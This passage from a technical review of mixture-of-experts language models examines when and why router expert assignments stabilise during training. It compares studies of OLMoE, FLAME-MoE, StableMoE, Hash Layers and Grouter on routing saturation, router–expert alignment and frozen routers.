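| OLMoE | 40% | 40% | 2.1 trillion | Top 8, with the end | Up to about 80% |
| OpenMoE-8B | 200 billion tokens onwards | From 18% | 200 billion or more | Expert shares of two token types | Nearly identical |

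Overlap with the final routing is in the same range for FLAME-MoE at 50% of its run and OLMoE at 40%, although OLMoE had by then processed about 180 times as many tokens. At the start of training, OLMoE's routing appears to settle much faster when progress is measured by share of the run, because 0.4% of its run is already 21 billion tokens.

The order changes when training is measured in tokens. After 21 billion tokens, the largest FLAME-MoE model was within a tenth of the end of its run, so its overlap with its final routing was bound to be high. After the same amount of text, OLMoE shared at most 60% of its selections with its final routing. Because saturation is measured against the end of a run, it depends on where the run stopped. If a FLAME-MoE model were trained for another five trillion tokens, its routing at 23 billion would probably look much less settled than its current curve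 suggests.

Early and later changes in routing may depend on different measures of training progress. In each run with measurements from the first 25 billion tokens, much of the routing structure was in place within that stretch, whether it was 0.4% of the run or all of it. The first stage therefore seems to depend more on how much text the model has processed, or how many updates it has had, than on the planned length of training. How much routing changes afterwards depends on how long training continues. Tokens and updates are hard to separate here because one step covers about 1 million tokens in the small models, 2 million in FLAME-MoE and 4 million in OLMoE.

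A cleaner test would train one model design for two different lengths and compare the routing at the same token counts. Jha and colleagues already have suitable runs. They trained some of their 80-million models on four times as many tokens to check whether repetition did the same damage, and it did. Comparing routing curves from those longer runs with the originals would show whether routing looks the same at step 400 in both.

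### A report of unstable routing

Xu and colleagues, who propose replacing the learned router with a fixed one, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They count a token as stable only if it keeps all its experts, and by that test routing remains highly unstable even after extensive training.

OLMoE could also score low on that test. At 40% of training, up to 80% of its selections matched the final ones. If each of a token's eight experts independently had an 80% chance of matching, all eight would match for only 17% of tokens. At the first checkpoint, where the figure was 60%, all eight would match for fewer than 2%. Real selections are not independent, so the true figures are probably higher. OLMoE's figures also come from comparing distant checkpoints, while Xu and colleagues compare neighbouring ones.

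Another experiment in the same paper suggests that routing becomes stable enough for the model to depend on it. Xu and colleagues randomized the router's outputs at different points in training. The model tolerated this after 1,000 steps, but at later stages its loss spiked. They conclude that experts specialize as routing stabilizes, which is hard to reconcile with routing that stays highly unstable throughout. Both findings could hold if most tokens keep going to the same experts while a minority of selections, perhaps mostly near the cutoff, keep changing. Their case for a fixed router depends heavily on the size of that minority, which exact match overstates.

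### Early and late layers

Routers settle at different speeds in different layers. In OLMoE, later layers saturated earlier, and layer 0, the first, settled significantly more slowly than all the others. A different team trained the FLAME-MoE models, in runs of very different length, and deeper layers again generally settled faster than shallow ones.

FLAME-MoE has no routing data for the first layer, which is dense in its models. DeepSeekMoE, an earlier family of models, also has a dense first layer, because the load on the experts took longer to even out there. Muennighoff and colleagues think this is linked to their finding that the first layer was the slowest to settle in OLMoE. If the first layer keeps changing which experts receive which tokens, one expert may suddenly get far more tokens than the others. The average saturation of a model with a dense first layer may be higher simply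 because it leaves that layer out.

A layer can still reorganize after its expert selections have settled. Kang and colleagues measured the share of one expert's tokens that a second expert also processes. In layer 18, the last layer of the largest FLAME-MoE model, the highest such share rose from 0.51 at the 10% checkpoint to 0.70 at the end of training. The trend was weaker in shallower layers, which generally settle more slowly.

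The other studies report less about depth or reach a different conclusion. Xue and colleagues saw no significant differences between OpenMoE's mixture layers in their routing plots. Jha and colleagues report agreement averaged over all layers, which would hide a slow first layer. Xu and colleagues claim that routing fluctuates more in deeper layers because small changes in early layers grow as they pass through the network. They therefore copied their fixed router from the first mixture layer of a finished model. In OLMoE, that layer was the last to settle.

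A difference in measures could produce this reversal too. Consider two hypothetical layers with eight active experts, compared at two neighbouring checkpoints.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that keep all eight experts | 90% | 50% |
| What happens to the other tokens | All eight experts change | One expert changes, seven stay |
| Average overlap | 90% | 94% |
| Tokens with an identical set | 90% | 50% |

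Layer B is the more stable layer by overlap but by far the less stable by exact match. If deep layers have many near-ties at the cutoff but few large changes, Muennighoff and colleagues and Xu and colleagues could both be right about their own measures. Computing both measures for each layer on the same OLMoE checkpoints would test this. Until someone does that, the evidence that deep layers settle first is better, because it comes from layer-by-layer curves for two model families.

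### Gaps in the checkpoints and larger models

OLMoE's routing was already more than halfway to its final state at the first checkpoint, and the later checkpoints can't show how it got there. The training code and data are public, so someone could rerun the first 5,000 steps, 0.4% of the original run, and save a checkpoint every 50 or 100 steps. The rerun would not reproduce the original model exactly, but it could show whether a larger model goes from chance to 60% agreement within a few hundred steps, as the small models did.

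What is known about routing in the later part of training is limited mostly by how little analysis has been done. The published OLMoE curves use four intermediate checkpoints out of about 240. Researchers could use the rest to find when each token's routing locks in and to separate tokens that drift from tokens that alternate. They could also examine the last 100 billion tokens of training, when Muennighoff and colleagues reshuffled the data and lowered the learning rate to zero. Every saturation figure is measured against the final checkpoint, so any change in routing during this last phase lowers all the earlier values.

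The test text is narrow as well. OLMoE's saturation figures come from general web text, whose tokens are spread fairly evenly across its experts, and the small models' figures come from eight web sequences. OLMoE's finished model routes scientific papers and code quite differently from web text, and one expert in layer 0 receives nearly all the tokens from arXiv papers. Routing for specialized text could settle sooner or later than for ordinary prose. Each long run was also done only once, so the curves don't show how much they would vary with different random starting weights.

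All of these models are small by the standards of 2025 and 2026. The largest, from FLAME-MoE, has 10.3 billion parameters and activates 1.7 billion. Xue and colleagues could not test for early routing in Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, two well-known models of the time, because neither had public intermediate checkpoints. Xu and colleagues took their router from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger and more recent model, but they used the finished version, which shows its routing only at the end of training.

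The best available guide for larger models is the trend within FLAME-MoE, where bigger models settled more slowly and the delay affected more of the shallow layers. If this trend continues, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would still change much of its early-layer routing well into training. But the trend covers only a 45-fold range of active parameters, and the larger models also had longer training runs. OLMoE has fewer active parameters than the largest FLAME-MoE model and trained on over 200 times as much text, yet its routing after 0.4% of training already had a corrected overlap of up to 54% with its final routing. This suggests that a larger model trained on trillions of tokens would also have much of its routing in place early in the run, with the first layers most likely to lag.

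## Why routing settles

When Xue and colleagues saw that OpenMoE's routing barely differed between checkpoints, they suggested a reason. If a token usually goes to one expert, they inferred, sending it to an expert that has not seen it would raise the loss a lot, and training would push it back. The feedback would work like this:

1. At the start, the router's random weights happen to give a token a slightly higher score with one expert.
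2. That expert runs, receives a gradient and gets better at this token and similar ones. Experts outside the top k learn nothing from it.
3. If a later update sends the token to a different expert, the prediction gets worse.
4. The gradient lowers the new expert's score for that token, which returns to its old expert.

Xue and colleagues did not test this. Their only evidence was the stable routing that the idea was meant to explain.

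### Does another expert do worse?

Xu and colleagues' experiment supports step 3 for a whole model, since randomizing the router's outputs began to do harm only as training went on. Jha and colleagues found weaker evidence for it. Repeated text made their routing more stable and their experts slightly more specialized, as measured by knocking out experts, but it could have caused the two changes separately.

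Random routing moves every token at once, often to experts the router would have ranked low, so it does not show what happens when one token moves to a close competitor. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, measured this in four finished models, including OLMoE. They took correct solutions that each model had written to hard maths problems. At one layer, one token at a time, they replaced the router's chosen experts with another set of the same size and recorded the probability the model then gave to the next token of the solution. To get alternative sets, they added random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-ranked experts and took the top k again, 32 times per token.

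They call a token confident if the alternatives gave the correct next token an average probability above 90%, and fragile if the average was 50% or less. The table shows results for the last layer in two of the models.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B, confident | Qwen3-30B-A3B, fragile | OLMoE, confident | OLMoE, fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 6.9% | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Router's set is the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 0.8% | 43.0% | 6.4% |
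| Router's set is among the best 10 | 80.5% | 36.7% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| Probability with the router's set | 99.6% | 40.2% | 99.9% | 57.3% |
| Probability with the best set | 99.8% | 60.6% | 99.9% | 78.1% |

For confident tokens, the choice of experts hardly matters, so sending a token to different experts has almost no effect. For fragile tokens, some other set usually does much better than the router's choice. That gap is partly an artefact of comparing against the best of 33 sets, which will beat a typical set even if the router chooses well. The rank of the router's set among the 33 is more informative. A random pick would rank first for 3% of tokens and in the top ten for 30%. On fragile tokens, Qwen3's router did about as well as a random pick, while OLMoE's did clearly better.

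In Qwen3, the probability with the router's own set of experts stayed close to the average over the alternative sets, for both easy and hard tokens. So the loss does not rise "a lot" when a token moves to a nearby set, at least at the end of training. Xue and colleagues' claim was about experts that have not seen the token at all, and the random-routing result still supports it. If only moves to distant experts raise the loss a lot, tokens should keep their general assignment while their choices near the top-k cutoff can still change.

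### No signal from the experts left out

Yoon and colleagues instead argue that routing is stable because the experts left out get no gradient that reflects what they would have computed. Training can therefore adjust the weights within the chosen set but gets no signal when another set would do better. A load-balancing rule does not supply that signal, because it depends on totals over many tokens.

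To test whether the router could learn better routes, researchers retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the weights, on comparisons between alternative sets of experts. This changed the success rates of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on competition maths. Some of the routing had therefore settled on worse sets of experts than the router could have learned to choose.

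If leaving its old experts raises the loss, a token that changes experts should soon return to them, but if training never compares the options, the token should often stay with its new experts. Counting how many tokens return across OLMoE's checkpoints would show which explanation fits better.

### One direction for the router and the expert

Neither explanation describes how a router's preference for one token extends to similar tokens. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) derives a link between the router and the experts from the gradients.

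Write $r_i$ for the router's row for expert $i$, so that the expert's score is $z_i = r_i \cdot x$. The experts in recent models use the gated form

$$E_i(x) = W_i^{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_i^{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_i^{\text{up}}x\big)$$

where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Let $u_{i,k}$ be row $k$ of $W_i^{\text{up}}$, the input weights of one neuron. The hidden state $x$ meets this row only in the product $u_{i,k} \cdot x$, just as it meets the router's row only in $r_i \cdot x$. The chain rule then gives

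$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \gamma_i\, x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{i,k}} = \delta_{i,k}\, x$$

with

$$\gamma_i = p_i\,\big(g \cdot E_i(x) - g \cdot y\big), \qquad \delta_{i,k} = p_i\,\big[(W_i^{\text{down}})^{\top} g\big]_k\,\big[\text{SiLU}(W_i^{\text{gate}}x)\big]_k$$

Here $g$ is again the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $y$. Both $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are single numbers, so each token moves the router's row and the neuron's weights along the same line, the direction of $x$. The rows of the gate matrix behave the same way. With plain gradient descent and step size $\eta$, the weights after many steps are

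$$r_i = r_i^{(0)} - \eta \sum_t \gamma_i^{(t)} x_t, \qquad u_{i,k} = u_{i,k}^{(0)} - \eta \sum_t \delta_{i,k}^{(t)} x_t$$

where both sums run over the tokens that went to expert $i$. The router's row and the expert's input weights are thus two weighted sums of the same tokens. A new token that resembles them tends to get a high score and a strong response from the expert.

This is only approximate for the router's row in OLMoE. The softmax there includes the losing experts, so their rows also move slightly along $x$. A balancing loss, which OLMoE also uses, adds a gradient to every row for every token.

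### Four tokens and two experts

Two experts and four tokens are enough to show the effect. Each expert is a single neuron, $E_i(x) = w_i \cdot x$, and each token goes only to the expert with the higher score. The output is $y = p_i E_i(x)$, where $p_i = 1/(1 + e^{-z_i})$ and $z_i$ is the chosen expert's score. The correct output is always 1, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2$, and the step size is 1. Both experts start with $w = (0.5,\ 0.5)$, and the router's rows start at $r_1 = (0.1,\ 0)$ and $r_2 = (0,\ 0.1)$.

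| Step | Token $x$ | Scores of experts 1 and 2 | Goes to | Router's row moves by | Expert's weights move by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.10 and 0 | 1 | 0.092 $x$ | 0.387 $x$ |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 and 0.10 | 2 | 0.092 $x$ | 0.387 $x$ |
| 3 | (1, 0.2) | 0.19 and 0.04 | 1 | 0.112 $x$ | 0.252 $x$ |
| 4 | (0.2, 1) | 0.08 and 0.19 | 2 | 0.112 $x$ | 0.252 $x$ |

Over the four steps, the router's row for expert 1 has moved by (0.204, 0.022) and the expert's weights by (0.639, 0.050). The directions of these two movements are less than 2 degrees apart.

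For a new token, (1, 0.1), expert 1 led by 0.09 in score before training, and sending the token to expert 2 would have raised the loss only from 0.253 to 0.262. After the four gradient updates, expert 1 led by 0.25, and the same switch would have raised the loss from 0.049 to 0.217. Neither expert had seen this token, but expert 1 had trained on two similar ones. This is the feedback that Xue and colleagues proposed.

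The router's row does not always follow the expert's weights. Suppose both experts start with $w = (-0.5,\ -0.5)$ instead, and the token (1, 0) comes up three times in a row. The first time, it goes to expert 1, which gives a negative output when the answer is 1. Expert 1's weights move towards $x$ to correct the error, but its router row moves away from $x$ because the output was harmful. The token's score with expert 1 falls to −0.06, so the second time it goes to expert 2, which makes the same error, and its score there falls to −0.16. The third time, the token returns to expert 1, whose output for it is now positive, and from then on expert 1's router row moves towards $x$. Similar early reshuffling could be one reason why the small models of Jha and colleagues kept almost none of their initial assignments after 200 steps.

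In a real expert with many neurons, $\delta_{i,k}$ is positive for some and negative for others, so sharing a direction for each token doesn't guarantee that the sums point the same way. Language models are also usually trained with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales each weight's update separately, which turns the overall update away from $x$, and it can move weights that received no gradient for the current token. Ahrac and colleagues say that under AdamW the shared history motivates an alignment between router and expert but does not guarantee it. Whether the alignment exists in practice therefore has to be measured.

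### Router scores and expert responses

Ahrac and colleagues looked for the alignment in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. They ran 1,000 English Wikipedia titles through each model and took the last token of each title. For every expert the router selected, they compared the expert's router score with the lengths of $W^{\text{gate}}x$ and $W^{\text{up}}x$, which measure how strongly the hidden state drives the expert's neurons. They standardized scores and lengths within each layer and expert, so experts with generally high scores could not produce a correlation. In all three models, higher scores went with stronger responses.

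Tokens that strongly activate every expert could produce part of this pattern. Comparing selected with unselected experts on the same token controls for this effect, but the results are mixed.

| Model | Difference in $W^{\text{gate}}x$ | Layers where it is positive | Difference in $W^{\text{up}}x$ | Layers where it is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 | 16 of 16 | +0.292 | 16 of 16 |
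| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | +0.166 | 48 of 48 | −0.014 | 13 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 | 22 of 40 | +0.281 | 39 of 40 |

The differences are measured in standard deviations and averaged over layers. Only OLMoE fully fits the prediction. In each of the other two models, one of the two matrices shows almost no effect. The derivation treats the matrices alike, so it does not explain why they differ.

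The researchers measured the correlation again at eleven OLMoE checkpoints and found it already present at the first, step 5,000. The gate matrix's correlation rose until step 20,000, about 84 billion tokens or 1.6% of the run, while the up matrix's was close to its peak from the first checkpoint. Both then declined but stayed positive.

To see what happened before step 5,000, they trained their own model with about a billion parameters and measured it at six points, from its random starting weights to step 40,000 (about 94 billion tokens). The correlation rose early and then partly declined. As a control, they recomputed the correlation twenty times with the experts shuffled within each layer, so that each router row was paired with some other expert. After the start of training, the correlation stayed higher for the true pairs than for the shuffled pairs, so the link is specific to each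 router row and its own expert.

OLMoE's expert choices kept moving closer to their final state long after step 20,000, while the link between scores and responses was weakening. If that link held routing in place, we would expect it to strengthen as routing settled. The balancing loss may have contributed to the weakening in OLMoE, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the link also weakened in the researchers' own model, which had no such loss. A strong link may be needed only while the assignments form, although no experiment has tested that.

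Correlations don't show whether an expert uses the information on which the router bases its choice. To test this, Ahrac and colleagues removed the part of each selected expert's input that lies along its router row, one OLMoE layer at a time, while keeping the expert choices and weights fixed. For comparison, they removed the part along each of 32 other directions taken from the same expert's weights. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing the median comparison direction. In the remaining layer, it slightly lowered the loss. Removing the router's direction did more harm than removing any of the 32 others in only one layer.

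This experiment probably overstates the effect. A selected token has a high score, so it tends to have a large component along the router's row. Removing that component changes the input more than removing a smaller one along a comparison direction. A stricter control would remove components of equal size along both directions.

### A router without learned weights

If a router row is mostly a summary of the tokens its expert has received, one could compute the summary directly and skip the learning. Ahrac and colleagues built such a router from K-means, a standard clustering method. Each expert $i$ has a centroid $c_i$, a running average of the hidden states sent to it, and a token's score is

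$$s_i(x) = \frac{c_i \cdot x}{\|c_i\|\,\|x\|} + b_i$$

where $b_i$ is a small offset that rises when the expert gets too few tokens and falls when it gets too many. The token goes to the experts with the highest scores, and each centroid then moves slightly towards the average of its new tokens:

$$c_i \leftarrow 0.99\, c_i + 0.01\, \bar{x}_i$$

No gradient reaches the router at any point, so it gets no information about whether an expert predicted well.

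The models had about a billion parameters and nine mixture layers, with six of 64 routed experts active per token, and were trained on 50 billion tokens of OLMoE's data mix. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a perplexity of 15 is like an even guess among 15 tokens. On the training text, perplexity was 15.40 with the K-means router and 15.01 with a learned router balanced by the same kind of offsets. The K-means router's perplexity was thus 2.6% higher, and the gap was similar on two sets of held-out text, but it spread tokens more evenly across experts.

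The difference came mainly from unusual tokens. The K-means model's loss was 0.061 higher on the rarest tenth of target tokens, but no higher on the most frequent ones. The gap was also 2.7 times as large for tokens whose sixth- and seventh-ranked experts had nearly equal scores in most layers as for tokens with a clear cutoff. K-means represents each group by its average, which fits typical members well, so one would expect it to do badly on rare tokens and on tokens between groups. The learned router evidently captures something about these tokens that the average does not.

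Ahrac and colleagues conclude that tracking centroids captures a substantial part of what routers learn. The 2.6% gap is hard to judge because their experiment has no badly routed model for comparison, such as one with random fixed assignments. If random assignments were only 4% worse than learned routing, the centroids would recover less than half of the benefit of learned routing. They also tested only one model size.

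The result is still relevant to the feedback argument. The K-means router assigns each token to the nearest centroid and moves that centroid towards its tokens, so the assignments can reinforce themselves without anyone measuring the penalty for a switch. A token's influence on its centroid fades quickly, halving after about 69 updates. Routing apparently does not depend on a long record of early training, because the effect of earlier assignments persists through the current ones.

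A K-means router can use groups that already exist in language. Every occurrence of a word enters the network as the same vector, and Xue and colleagues found that OpenMoE's experts receive similar words. "Have", "has" and "had" were among the words most often routed to one expert, and "can", "will" and "would" among those routed to another. Ahrac and colleagues report the K-means model's loss and load but not how often tokens change experts. Comparing adjacent-checkpoint agreement in this model and its counterpart with a learned router would show how much of the settling happens without any signal from the loss.

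### Theorems about staged learning

Theorists have studied the same process in models simple enough to analyse exactly. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, consider inputs from several clusters. Each input contains a vector that marks its cluster, a vector that carries the answer, a decoy that carries a possibly wrong answer from another cluster, and noise. If the decoy is as strong as the answer, a single expert of the kind they study gets at most 87.5% of the answers right. A mixture of nonlinear experts gets nearly all of them right, and the proof divides its training into two stages:

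- **Exploration.** The router starts at zero, so random noise added to the scores spreads the inputs almost evenly. Every expert sees every cluster, but each improves fastest on the cluster whose answer vector its random starting weights happened to match best.
- **Router learning.** Once the experts differ, the router learns the cluster markers and sends each cluster to the experts that are good at it.

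In one run by Chen and colleagues, eight experts began with about 2,000 of 16,000 inputs each. By the end, four experts each received one whole cluster, and the other four received no inputs. The proof requires normalized gradient steps, so that an expert with more inputs does not learn faster. Chen and colleagues point out that otherwise favoured experts train faster, get selected more often and pull further ahead. Their theorem therefore shows that a stable division of labour can form even without this part of the feedback.

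Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, find a similar order for a regression task, in which the model predicts a number. Once each expert has partly learned its cluster's function, the router can tell the experts apart and divide the inputs among them. The experts learn the full function afterward. A router can therefore settle before its experts have done most of their learning.

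In both analyses, experts and router learn at least partly in sequence. Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Guided by the Experts*, train them together on the task of imitating a smaller mixture model. Let $a$ measure how well an expert matches its target in that model, and $b$ how well the router's row matches its own. Early in training, both change at rates that depend on the expert:

$$\frac{da}{dt} \propto a^2, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} \propto a^3$$

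The router's row hardly moves while $a$ is small and catches up once the expert has improved. The squared term also amplifies small initial differences. Setting the constant to 1 gives $a(t) = 1/(1/a_0 - t)$. If two experts start at 0.03 and 0.02 for the same target, the first reaches 0.5 at $t = 31.3$, when the second is still at 0.054. The ratio between them has grown from 1.5 to more than 9, so a random difference at the start can decide a lasting assignment.

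### Where the theorems stop applying

| | Chen and colleagues | Kawata and colleagues | Liao and Kyrillidis | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Fixed clusters, markers at right angles | Fixed Gaussian clusters | One Gaussian cloud | Hidden states that change as lower layers train |
| Experts per input | 1, with noise on the scores | 1, later all with a score of at least 0 | All | 8 of 64 |
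| Order of training | Together, router starts at zero | Separate phases, experts restart after the router has learned | Together | Together |
| Mixture layers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The most important difference between these analyses and language models is the number of experts relative to clusters. All three analyses require more experts than clusters or targets, so each expert can end up with one. A language model has 64 experts in a layer and surely far more than 64 kinds of text, so every expert has to serve many kinds, and the theorems do not cover how it ends up with its particular combination. Liao and Kyrillidis also run every expert on every input, so their setup lacks the missing gradients to which Yoon and colleagues attribute the stability.

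Routing may also become fairly stable before the experts differ much. Randomizing the routing at step 1,000 did little harm to Xu and colleagues' model, which suggests that its experts were still close to interchangeable. In the small models of Jha and colleagues, most tokens were already keeping their top expert by step 600. These results are only a hint, because the models and step sizes differ and the two step counts are not directly comparable. Early stability would fit the K-means picture, in which the router groups similar hidden states whatever the experts can do, better than the theorems. The theorems could still hold if very small differences between experts are enough to guide the router. Measuring both routing agreement and the harm from swapping experts at many early checkpoints of one run would show which happens first.

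None of these accounts explains why a layer's depth affects when its routing settles. The gradient derivation is the same in every layer, and the theorems cover only a single layer. In OLMoE, the first layer settles last. If changing hidden states were the main obstacle to stable routing, it should settle first, because it has the fewest trained weights below it.

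## Routing fluctuation, and whether to freeze the router

Routing in the open models became fairly stable without any rule requiring it. A developer could also freeze the routing deliberately, but researchers disagree about whether that would help. Some argue that learned routing keeps changing for too long and wastes training, while others argue that it settles too soon, before the experts have learned much.

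### Training experts that the finished model won't use

In *StableMoE*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) introduced the term routing fluctuation for when the same input goes to different experts during training. They studied models in which each token uses one expert. If the router in such a model sends a word to expert 3 the first 60 times it appears in training and to expert 7 the next 40 times, both experts learn from the word, but the finished model uses only expert 7 for it. The 60 updates to expert 3 help only as far as they improve its handling of other words. Fluctuation matters less when each token uses eight experts, because a token that switches one expert still trains the other seven.

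To measure fluctuation, they trained a model with BASE Layer, an earlier routing method, for 60,000 steps, or about 31 billion tokens. Every 500 steps they recorded which expert each token in a validation text was routed to, and they found the last step at which that expert differed from the token's final one. This shows when each token's routing settled, which saturation cannot show.

| Point in the run | Tokens that still change expert afterwards | Top-1 saturation is therefore at least |
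|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.9% | 59.1% |
| 50% | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| 80% | 15.4% | 84.6% |

The last column follows from the definition, because a token that stays with its final expert from some point onward must already be assigned to that expert at that point. The halfway value is close to FLAME-MoE's, where most layers had passed 70% overlap midway through a 23-billion-token run. Dai and colleagues emphasized the tokens that had yet to settle, whereas the later studies emphasized the settled ones.

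BASE Layer may also fluctuate more than an ordinary router. *BASE Layers* (2021) describes a method that scores every token against every expert, then looks for the assignment with the highest total score that gives each expert an equal number of tokens. The method shuffles tokens randomly between processors before the assignment step, so a token's expert depends on which other tokens it is grouped with. If Dai and colleagues kept this rule when they ran the validation text, some tokens could have changed experts without any change in the weights.

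### Learning a routing table, then freezing it

Their remedy, also called StableMoE, splits training in two. For the first 10% of the steps, the model trains a router in the usual way. A token goes to the expert $a$ with the highest score $z_i = r_i \cdot x$, and the layer's output is

$$y = \sigma(z_a)\,E_a(x)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. If the expert's output lowers the loss, training raises the score, so similar tokens tend to collect at an expert that serves them well. A balancing loss lowers the scores of overloaded experts.

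Meanwhile, a much smaller router learns to copy these choices without reading the hidden state. It stores a list of 50 numbers, $d(v)$, for each vocabulary entry $v$ and a row $\hat r_i$ for each expert, and training minimizes

$$L_{\text{copy}} = -\ln \frac{e^{\hat r_a \cdot d(v)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j \cdot d(v)}}$$

where $a$ is the expert that the main router chose. At the switch, the small router stops learning. From then on it picks the expert for every token, both in training and in the finished model. The balancing and copying losses drop out, which leaves only the language-modelling loss. The main router's score still sets the weight $\sigma$, so an expert's contribution can keep changing in size after the choice of expert is final.

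The small router sees only the vocabulary entry, so the second stage is effectively a learned lookup table. Every occurrence of "bank" goes to the same expert, whatever the sentence. In one trained model, an expert received mainly pronouns, another numerals and another adjectives. Dai and colleagues also tried small routers that read the surrounding words. With the switch at 25% of training, these reached validation perplexities of 19.38 to 19.65, compared with 19.34 for the lookup table. They suspect that the original router's choice among 32 experts carries too little information to train a more complex router to imitate it.

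The table compares the full method with a dense model that needs about the same amount of computation and with three other routing methods. Switch Transformer trains its router throughout, and Hash Layer uses a routing table fixed in advance.

| Validation perplexity | 32 experts | 64 experts, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 23.02 | 18.86 |
| Switch Transformer | 19.79 | 16.62 |
| BASE Layer | 20.04 | 16.36 |
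| Hash Layer | 19.63 | 16.37 |
| StableMoE | 19.28 | 16.22 |

StableMoE outperformed the next best method by 1.8% in the smaller model and 0.9% in the larger one. In translation from nine languages into English, it had the best average score, though BASE Layer did better on three of the nine.

Freezing the router accounts for less than half of StableMoE's lead over Switch Transformer. Dai and colleagues also trained their smaller model with the router never frozen, and with it frozen at later points.

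| Routing frozen after | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 10% of training | 19.28 |
| 25% | 19.34 |
| 50% | 19.41 |
| Never | 19.48 |

Without freezing, the model's perplexity was still 0.31 better than Switch Transformer's, so that part of the gain comes from the design of the first stage. Freezing at 10% improved it by another 0.20. Freezing BASE Layer's routing in the same way lowered its perplexity by 0.63, but it also replaced the balanced assignment with a lookup table, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The steady trend in the table favours freezing early, and the best point may be before 10%, the earliest tried. But the differences are about 0.3%, with one figure per setting, so chance could account for some of the order.

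### Routing that was never learned

A fixed routing table is a useful control for any claim about learned routing. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) assigned each vocabulary entry to an expert before training and never changed the assignment. They tested several kinds of table on Reddit comments, with a single mixture layer of 64 experts.

| How tokens reach their expert | Validation perplexity |
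|---|---|
| No experts, dense model | 24.90 |
| Learned from the hidden state (Switch) | 23.65 |
| Learned from the token's identity alone | 23.43 |
| Fixed at random | 23.22 |
| Fixed, with balanced loads | 23.16 |
| Fixed, similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Fixed, similar tokens spread apart | 23.17 |
| Fixed by position in the text | 25.07 |

Roller and colleagues found that a random table assigning tokens to experts beat the learned router. Routing by position did no better than having no experts, so the table has to depend on the content of the text. Its other details mattered little, except that grouping similar tokens together hurt. They suggest that similar tokens need the finest distinctions, which are easier to make with separate weights. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation of Dai and colleagues, who credit their method's success to grouping similar tokens. It also counts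 against the K-means router of Ahrac and colleagues, though less directly, because that router groups hidden states, which carry context, rather than vocabulary entries.

Fixed tables don't always beat learned routers. With five mixture layers of 16 experts each, the learned router did better when its balancing loss was well tuned (23.00 against 23.21). It also did better on a Wikipedia dataset with a vocabulary of 267,000 entries. Tables can also load experts unevenly. If commas make up 4% of the text, the expert that receives them gets at least 2.6 times its fair share in a layer of 64 experts, and 5.1 times in a layer of 128. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) reports that balance worsens as experts are added, and that a cleverer assignment helped only at intermediate numbers of experts. Roller and colleagues concluded from their own success with fixed tables that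 perhaps no current method was routing particularly well.

In an experiment in Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, consistent routing mattered far more than learned routing. The models were small, with four experts per layer, two of them active. On English web text, perplexity was 22.69 with the router frozen at its random starting weights and 22.63 with a learned router. On Wikipedia in four languages, the frozen router did slightly better, at 9.81 against 9.91. Drawing new random router weights at every step raised perplexity by 19% on both datasets, to above that of a dense model with the same active parameters.

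Fan and colleagues' router still takes the hidden state as input, so a token can change experts as the layers below train. Freezing the router's weights therefore constrains routing less than freezing the assignment of tokens to experts, as Dai and colleagues did. Fan and colleagues think a useful division of labour emerges anyway because the token embeddings adapt to the random router.

### Taking the routing from a finished model

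Xu and colleagues go further than Dai and colleagues and object to learning the routing during the run at all. In their account, experts trained together with a router chase a moving target. They express the cost as the gap between the gradient that the experts receive and the one they would receive under the best router:

$$E_{\text{opt}} = \sum_t \big\| \nabla_{e} L(\theta_r^{t}) - \nabla_{e} L(\theta_r^{*}) \big\|$$

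Here $\nabla_e L$ is the gradient on the experts' weights, $\theta_r^t$ is the router at step $t$, and $\theta_r^*$ is the best router. The formula assumes that one best router exists throughout training. But which expert is best for a token depends on what the experts have learned so far, and at the start they are interchangeable. A finished model can therefore supply at most a good way of grouping tokens.

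Their method, Grouter, obtains the grouping in these steps:

1. Train a small network of three transformer layers to reproduce the router scores in the first mixture layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 2.6 billion tokens of web text. It reads the raw tokens and needs nothing from the model it will serve.
2. Adapt it to the new model's number of experts. To reduce the number, merge experts that the router often selects together.
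3. Retrain only its last layer, on about 50 million tokens, to even out the load.
4. Freeze it, and let it choose the experts in every mixture layer of the new model.

Because the routing choices no longer depend on the model in training, Xu and colleagues can compute them in advance and place the data near the experts it will need. This raised training speed by 33.5% on one machine and 15.5% on four. They also report that a 550-million-parameter model with Grouter needed only 23.3% of the data to match the loss of the best baseline, and that with equal data its loss was up to 0.85 lower. Other target models also improved.

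| Target model | Training tokens | Loss, learned router | Loss, Grouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-GPT-OSS | 30 billion | 3.346 | 2.940 |
| Mini-DS-V2-Lite | 30 billion | 3.057 | 2.469 |
| Mini-Qwen3 | 50 billion | 2.740 | 1.763 |
| Small-Qwen3 | 50 billion | 2.633 | 1.648 |

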